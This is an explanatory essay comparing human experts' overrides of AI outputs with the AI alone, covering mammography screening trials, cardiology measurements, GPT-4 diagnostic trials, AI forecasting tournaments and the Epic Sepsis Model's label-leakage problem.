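At each screening visit, a woman has a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of both breasts. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two readers judge each mammogram independently. A meta-analysis cited by Lång (2023) suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened. If either reader suspects cancer, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting (called arbitration in Britain), where two or more readers decide together whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026),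 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, define interval cancers as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose between two rounds or within two years of the last round.

An AI that also reads the mammogram can flag a case that the radiologists thought was normal. If the consensus meeting then decides against a recall, it has overridden the AI. Researchers can score this override by checking whether the woman turns out to have cancer.

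Consensus meetings also dismiss some correct flags raised by people. In Norway's program, where two people read each mammogram, one of them had scored it negative in 23% of the cancers found at screening, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Women whose cases the meeting had dismissed were more likely to be diagnosed with cancer later than women whom both readers had cleared. The dismissed flags therefore contained some information about who had cancer, though the meeting may still have been right to dismiss most of them.

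### Using the AI to assign readers

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score, but they were to turn on the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their own reading.

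Radiologists in the trial made the final decision, but they were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Screening with AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 women screened with double reading. It took 44% fewer readings. The share of women recalled was 8% higher with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, and the false-positive rate was almost the same.

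HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. By these counts, screening caught about 80% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other group. The researchers sized the trial to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, so the trial is stronger evidence that the new method is safe than that it prevents interval cancers.

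Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless these differences are due to chance, they suggest that most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Whether a reader is wrong to dismiss a flag for such a cancer depends on how fast the cancer would have grown.

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists improved the results by dismissing the AI's marks.

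### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Its AI, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tagged 57% of all mammograms as normal and rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious mammogram normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. If the radiologist accepted it, a consensus meeting still had to agree before the woman was recalled.

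Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and some used it mainly for those tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this, but a randomized trial would be more reliable. After this correction, readers using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for readers without it. Readers using AI also recalled slightly fewer women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

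Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to the recall of 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. That is 38%, compared with about 15% of all the women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but each mammogram had a second reader, who might have caught some of them without the alerts.

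Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. When Eisemann and colleagues published their results, they didn't know how many of those women had cancer, and planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Until then, it is unclear whether the radiologists were rejecting false alarms or missing cancers.

The study has clearer data on overrides in the other direction. In the AI group, readers sent 8,032 mammograms that the AI had tagged normal to consensus meetings. Radiologists at these meetings recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found this way, compared with fewer than 3 for each cancer found through accepted alerts.

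Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. This comes close to directly measuring what radiologists added on the cases the AI called normal, which was a few extra cancers detected and many needless recalls. It doesn't count cancers in this group that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

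### Flags raised only by the AI

In the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus meeting. The two radiologists there could see the AI's scores and marks and decided whether to recall the woman.

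Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened with other combinations of readers.

| First readers | Cases sent to the meeting | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

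With the AI as the only first reader, the hospital would have found nearly as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. Radiologists at the meeting would still have dismissed 2,301 of the AI's 3,162 flags. Without the meeting, the hospital would have recalled almost four times as many women.

The first and last rows of the table show that the AI flagged 1,898 mammograms that neither radiologist had. The meeting recalled 87 of the women, and 19 had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of the same trial, on how the meeting treated flags from different readers.

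| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The meeting was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as one flagged only by the AI. Among the women it recalled, however, cancer was over six times as common in those flagged only by the AI as in those flagged by one radiologist. This looks like automation neglect. Dembrower and colleagues think the meeting was more inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because its members knew two colleagues had found nothing suspicious.

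The table doesn't prove that the meeting was too strict, however. Suppose the AI alone flags 100 women, of whom 5 have an obvious cancer and 95 are obvious false alarms. A meeting that recalls only those 5 makes no mistakes, even though every woman it recalls has cancer. To judge whether the real meeting was too strict, we would need to know how many of the 1,811 women it didn't recall had cancer. Dembrower and colleagues couldn't tell, because only recalled women could have a biopsy. The researchers planned a follow-up after 23 months.

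A German screening unit was more willing to act on such flags. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women. Their totals imply that the AI alone flagged 861 mammograms and that the meeting recalled 149 of these women, or 17%, of whom 10 had cancer. That is about 1.2 cancers per 100 flags, close to the 1.0 in Stockholm, although the German meeting recalled nearly four times as large a share of the flagged women. This might mean that the Stockholm meeting's extra dismissals missed few cancers, but the hospitals used different AI systems and screened women of different ages. Lehnen and colleagues also counted every woman who was not recalled as free of cancer, so their study can't show how many dismissals were wrong.

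### How many dismissed flags were cancers

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from two London screening centers, so they already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer in the following 39 months. One arm used the decisions of the two original readers, and in the other a Google AI replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases under each center's usual rules. The final analysis covered 45,602 women.

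The arbitrators rejected the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not, so about 1 in 26 of the rejected flags was a cancer. Among the women they recalled in the AI arm, about 1 in 5 had cancer. The arbitrators were therefore good at telling correct flags from false ones.

The arbitrators avoided about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed, so accepting all the rejected flags would have been better only if missing a cancer did more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless recall. A better arbitrator might have picked out more of the 93 without accepting every flag.

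Some of the 93 would have been hard to find even with a recall. Expert readers recorded the cancer's position for 84 of them. In 36, the AI marked only the wrong places, so its flag was right partly by luck. In 24, it marked only the cancer. In the other 24, it marked at least one cancer but also marked a wrong place or missed a second cancer.

The dismissals mainly hurt early detection. The original screening had found only 13 of the 93 dismissed cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. Before arbitration, the reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares fell to about 8% for the reader and the AI and about 6% for two human readers. Replacing the second reader with the AI therefore kept accuracy about the same and cut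 the number of initial readings by 46%, but did not lead to clearly earlier diagnoses.

The arbitrators could see earlier mammograms, but the AI could not. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with 51% of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some flags because nothing seemed to have changed since the last visit. If so, information that often helps to rule out cancer misled them in these cases. The AI's misplaced marks may also have led them to dismiss flags. It had drawn an average of 1.27 marks in the wrong place for the women whose cancers were dismissed, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

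The readers were working on old cases, so their decisions affected no patients, and they may have been more or less cautious than in a clinic. Several of the researchers worked for Google. The follow-up is still a much stronger reference standard than another panel's verdict would be.

Later review by experts can't replace follow-up, because some cancers that an AI marks are invisible to people even in hindsight. In a study from Norway's breast screening program, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reviewers looked again at the screening mammograms of 120 women who later had interval cancers and whose images had received the AI's top score. The AI had marked the right place in 93 cases, but the reviewers still classified 37 of those mammograms as true negatives. Without knowing that cancer followed, they would probably have scored the AI's marks in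 those 37 cases as false alarms.

### Accepting wrong suggestions

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues found that incorrect AI suggestions misled mammogram readers at every level of experience. Because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong, they could measure this automation bias directly. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the bias does in practice, which also depends on how often the system is wrong.

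PRAIM gives weaker but more recent evidence from routine screening. Among mammograms that the AI had tagged normal, readers in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. Readers in the control group, who used other software, found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The lower rate in the AI group would make sense if a "normal" tag made readers less watchful. But the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't fit that explanation. The numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups of women may have differed because the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI.

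Under the same arrangement, a reader might trust a "normal" tag too much and an alert too little, since both errors lead to the same easy decision not to recall the woman. Readers' overall rate of agreement with the AI would not reveal this.

### Corrections to heart scans

Cardiologists often correct a measurement instead of accepting or dismissing a flag. One such measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. The sonographer who makes the ultrasound scan often measures it first, and a cardiologist then reviews the measurement and issues the report.

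In a randomized trial by He and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023, cardiologists reviewed initial measurements from either an AI or a sonographer without knowing which. They changed the AI's measurements less often, and by less on average. Because they didn't know the source, trust in AI or suspicion of it can't easily explain the difference.

The result suggests that the AI's first measurements were closer to what cardiologists would accept. It doesn't show whether the cardiologists' corrections improved accuracy, because a score against their own final reports would count every change as an improvement. To find out, researchers would need a separate measurement of the same heart, such as an MRI scan.

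### Who should read what

The screening studies make a good case for dividing work between people and AI. In MASAI, one radiologist with AI support was enough for about 90% of mammograms. PRAIM suggests that radiologists add little on mammograms that an AI confidently classifies as normal, but consensus meetings removed thousands of the AI's false alarms. For chest X-rays, the best division also had radiologists skip the AI's confident negatives, though this result was calculated rather than tested in a trial.

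Counting cancers can make the AI's first reading look more complete than it is. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, including four that were triple-negative, a type that is often aggressive. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a slower-growing type. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, screening would have gained the 10 cancers that only the AI detected but lost 4 or 5 others. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check which cancers a new division of work misses as well as how many.

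The large prospective studies tested whole workflows, so a good result doesn't show that the overrides helped. A program could find more cancers than double reading even if its consensus meetings dismissed too many of the AI's flags, or too few. As in the bail study, some outcomes are missing, but here most of them can be learned by waiting.

Researchers can also avoid the wait by testing women whom the radiologists have cleared. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which invited women with a negative mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned the women who agreed to take part to either get an MRI scan or not. The scans show how many cancers the radiologists had missed in women the AI rated as high risk. The researchers also planned to compare advanced cancers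 in the two groups over 27 months, which can show whether finding cancers early leads to fewer advanced ones.

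## Language models in diagnosis and in forecasting world events

A breast-screening AI scores a mammogram, and radiologists accept or dismiss the score. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can respond in sentences to questions about almost any problem, such as what disease a patient has or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. The doctor or forecaster usually chooses the question as well as what to do with the answer, so it can be hard to tell whether they overrode the model or never asked it the right question.

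### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 50 physicians in the United States in late 2023. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and the rest could use only the references. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases describing real patients' symptoms, examinations and laboratory results. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

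For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the physician was in. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, the same as a single good next step.

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using instructions they had refined beforehand. Its median score was 92%, which was 16 points higher than the median for physicians who used it.

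However, the physicians did not have to look at the answer that scored 92%. They typed their own questions, and a physician who asked GPT-4 only about one blood test would still count as assisted. The trial therefore shows the effect of giving physicians access to a chatbot, not the effect of showing them a good answer that they could change.

The size of GPT-4's lead is also uncertain. The estimate comes from three runs on the same six cases, and the confidence interval for the lead over unassisted physicians is 2 to 30 points. The marking may have favored GPT-4 because it rewarded complete lists. A hurried physician who named the right disease but wrote little about the alternatives would lose marks, while a language model can write out every finding in seconds. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the confidence interval (0.7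 to 2.8) is too wide to show whether GPT-4 helped.

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might do better with training in how to question the model, or with hospital software that has good instructions built in. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed the model's correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to train some physicians and not others, or show everyone the model's full answer before they commit to their own. They would also need to test the model alone, since trained physicians could beat untrained ones and still do worse than the model.

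The trial also provides little evidence about what physicians do when the model is wrong, because GPT-4 was rarely far wrong on these cases. Giving physicians deliberately wrong answers from a model would show how much harm their trust in it can do, as the planted suggestions did in the mammogram experiment on automation bias.

GPT-4 did help in a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which gave 92 physicians five patient-management cases, with a marking scheme that experts had agreed on beforehand. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and that physicians took about two minutes longer per case. The review suggests that the tasks, the information given, the scoring or how physicians used the model could explain why the two trials differ. The extra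 time might also matter, because physicians who spend longer on a case can write more of what the graders are looking for.

### What written cases leave out

In the study by Goh and colleagues, clinicians had already done much of the diagnostic work before GPT-4 or the physicians saw a case. The researchers replaced the term "livedo reticularis", which would have given a diagnosis away, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. That made the case harder, but a clinician had still looked at the patient's skin, noticed the rash and judged it worth recording. In a clinic, a doctor has to decide which questions to ask and where to look, and a model that receives only the doctor's notes can't account for a rash the doctor missed.

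Written cases also leave out the private information a physician would have. The physicians and GPT-4 read the same text, so the trial could test only the same-information version of efficiency. A physician who can see that a patient is more breathless than last week may be able to correct a model that outperforms them on written cases. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't support letting language models diagnose without a physician's oversight.

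Simulated consultations, such as those in the 2026 copilot trial, are a little closer to practice, but that trial compared physicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether they improved on the AI alone. GPT-4 was about three and a half years old by the autumn of 2026, so neither of the GPT-4 trials can show how far physicians now lag behind the best models or how much they add to them.

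### How forecasting tournaments work

Organizers of forecasting tournaments ask entrants for the probabilities of future events, such as OpenAI filing for a stock market listing by a certain date. They later score those probabilities against what happened, so the scores don't depend on a panel's opinion as they do in the diagnostic trials.

A crowd's forecast is usually the median or average of its members' forecasts. If three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of about 0.12 (lower is better). The crowd's forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is better than the average member but worse than the best one, whom nobody could have identified from this question alone.

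Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with prices on Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports average Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 races. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him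 43%. That race accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the two scores, so 16 races are weak evidence of which forecasts are more accurate.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best comparisons between people and forecasting programs (bots) use questions whose answers aren't yet known, because a model tested on past events may have read about the outcome. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs bot tournaments called FutureEval. A team of ten experienced forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots using only questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

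The next table gives the bot team's average score against the Pro team for each season in which the two were compared. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, and the last one comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
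|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots didn't clearly gain on the Pros until 2026, when they almost caught up. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer season, down from nine in the spring. The 95% confidence interval around the bots' score also narrowed, from about 17 points in the spring of 2025 to about 7 a year later, with a similar number of questions. The two teams' scores on the same question had therefore moved closer together, perhaps because their forecasts had become more alike.

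In the summer season, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of the ten best. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same instructions, and the best of them used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The outside bots that finished ahead of it typically added their own searches and combined several forecasts.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a tournament open to both people and bots. Hindustan Times reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

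The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. Its entrants aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and they earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, which favors a program that can update its forecasts every day. Rankings also depend heavily on how many questions each entrant answers. In the spring Cup, a Metaculus bot that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches, though the author now thinks AI is close to human performance.

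A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so it has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

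ForecastBench also tests whether AI systems can improve on a human crowd. For some questions, it gives entrants the current price from a prediction market or forecasting platform, so an entrant that submits a different number is overriding the crowd. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by 11 August 2026, 442 of 527 entrants had scored worse than the prices they were given, and none had clearly beaten them after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 entrants would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% threshold even if all 527 were exactly as good as it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the prices. Their near tie on these questions may therefore mean only that both stayed close to a price that is hard to improve on.

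### Adding people to AI forecasts

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Many forecasters already do this in some form. According to the synthesis of Metaculus's research, Pros use language models too, so their scores partly reflect what people can do with AI help. Without that help, the bots might already be ahead of them.

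People with an AI assistant usually forecast better than people without one. The same synthesis cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Like the copilot trial, this comparison doesn't show whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) did measure the AI alone, in a pilot study with teams of three in Berkeley, California. Participants forecast Polymarket questions that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked either without AI or with one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they used it. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100.

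| Forecaster | Number | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket prices | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without it but far worse than the models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than 25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Ming thinks they used the model to reinforce their own reasoning instead of challenging it.

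The nine people who reasoned with the AI are the study's best evidence that a person can add something. They had lower error than each of the four models, but their lead over the models' average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and they were slightly behind the market on average. Ming identified them afterward from how they worked, so a company couldn't tell in advance which of its forecasters would belong to this group. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, and Ming has planned a larger study. Oddly, people who mostly copied the AI had almost twice its error, which suggests that they did more than copy or got worse answers from it than Ming did.

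Formulas can also combine the forecasts, which removes the risk that people will misuse them. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* on 4,974 questions, most of which already had a forecast from a market or a crowd. They added forecasts from four open models from 2024 and 2025 that could not search for news. The best model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts. But a formula that learned from past questions how much weight to give each source improved the Brier score of the existing forecasts by 3.35% (1.80% to 4.90%), from about 0.076 to 0.073.

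The formula moves the existing forecast part of the way towards the model's. If a market puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% and the model says 55%, a weight of 0.2 on the model gives 67%. This helps only if the market tends to be too high when the model's forecast is lower. The corrections were larger for markets and crowds with few participants, perhaps because they had left more information unused. When the researchers showed the model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the possible gain from combining them fell by about half. People who want to improve on an AI's forecast may likewise do better to write down their own before seeing it.

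Here the people were stronger forecasters than the models. The result suggests that a weaker human forecaster could also improve a stronger AI's forecasts, but it doesn't show that they would.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found much less to gain. They built a rule for people who don't know how accurate an AI is. The rule uses the AI's forecast only as far as it can safely help. On ForecastBench questions, using the rule with OpenAI's GPT-5 gave an error of 0.154, the same as the human forecasts after a statistical correction. GPT-5's errors and the human errors had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.

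Part of that correlation may arise because the questions have yes-or-no answers. Two forecasters who answer 60% to everything both miss by 40 points when the event happens and by 60 points the other way when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even if they had unrelated reasons for saying 60%. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.216, and the rule cut the error by about 3%. Asking GPT-5 to argue against the usual view made the correlation negative there and increased the reduction to about 6%. Byun and Wilder's rule is cautious by design, so these figures are closer to a guaranteed gain than to the largest gain possible for someone who knew GPT-5's record.

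Some improvements to bots' forecasts don't need human judgment. The Metaculus synthesis reports that rescaling the bots' probabilities to fit past outcomes cut their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in the first half of 2025, so a formula could predict the direction of some of their errors. Bot makers also describe programs that treat an open question as already settled and submit a near-certain forecast. A person with no forecasting skill could catch that by reading the question.

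None of these studies let superforecasters edit the forecasts of a leading 2026 system, which would be the most direct test of whether people still improve accuracy. Metaculus already has the Pros' and the bots' forecasts for the same questions, so it could start by scoring the average of the two teams. If the average beat the bots, the Pros would have some information the bots lacked, even in a season when the Pros only tied them.

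People may have more to add on questions that forecasting tournaments rarely include. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told its author that AI was probably still behind superforecasters on these. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasting events years away, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

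These findings may not last long. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and it was the best language model among the ForecastBench results cited in the Metaculus synthesis. The Forecasting Research Institute projected at the time that AI would catch up around November 2026, but it announced likely parity in July 2026. The synthesis, which covered research up to May 2026, still described Pros as ahead in every comparison. By 2 September, Metaculus had published the spring results under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

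## Sepsis alerts: a widely deployed model that trailed clinicians

Most of the systems described so far were at least as accurate as the experts who could override them, but the Epic Sepsis Model is an exception. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it to warn staff about sepsis, a deadly complication of infection, but its first version usually alerted them after they had already started to act.

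Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and many patients who have them need only a course of antibiotics at home.

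### From hospital record to alert

Epic Systems' electronic medical record software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

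The first version is a regression formula that gives each fact it uses from the patient's record a fixed weight and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes throughout the patient's stay and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

A doctor who dismisses an alert is overriding the system. But unlike a planner who edits a sales forecast, the doctor forms an opinion without waiting for the system, so an alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor would have acted anyway.

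### The 2021 validation

Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the first version in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. At the threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

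The researchers also counted the cases in which an alert might have changed the treatment. They called antibiotics timely if the patient got them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Only 183 patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and did not get timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. The other 660 correctly flagged patients got timely antibiotics anyway.

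Finding 183 such patients in less than eleven months might still be worth the effort, and an alert might also have sped up treatment for some of the 660. The researchers studied past records, so they couldn't tell how staff would have responded.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to determine which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients.

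### How a score can borrow a doctor's suspicion

The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. In old records, patients on antibiotics often turned out to have sepsis, so a formula fitted to those records will raise the score of anyone given antibiotics. But doctors order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so in this invented example the score uses the doctor's orders as evidence.

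| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A patient arrives with a fever and a fast pulse | 3 |
| 15:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) and a lactate test (a sign that organs are short of oxygen) | 3 |
| 15:20 | The software recalculates the score, and the record now includes the orders | 8 |
| 17:00 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 8 |

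The alert appears at 15:20, 100 minutes before the patient officially has sepsis. In what researchers call label leakage, a study that counts every alert before 17:00 as a success will credit the model with an early warning, even though the doctor had ordered treatment 20 minutes before the alert.

Such an alert could also do harm. Suppose the doctor thought sepsis was possible but unlikely, and ordered the tests to be safe. If the doctor then takes the alert as a second opinion, their own order will have made them more confident that the patient has sepsis. This is the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, except that here the system may have added no new evidence.

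Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores it produced after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The strictest version counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria and before anyone ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

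| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The strong result in the first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The last row covers the only scores that could have alerted a doctor who had not yet suspected anything, and on those the model does no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

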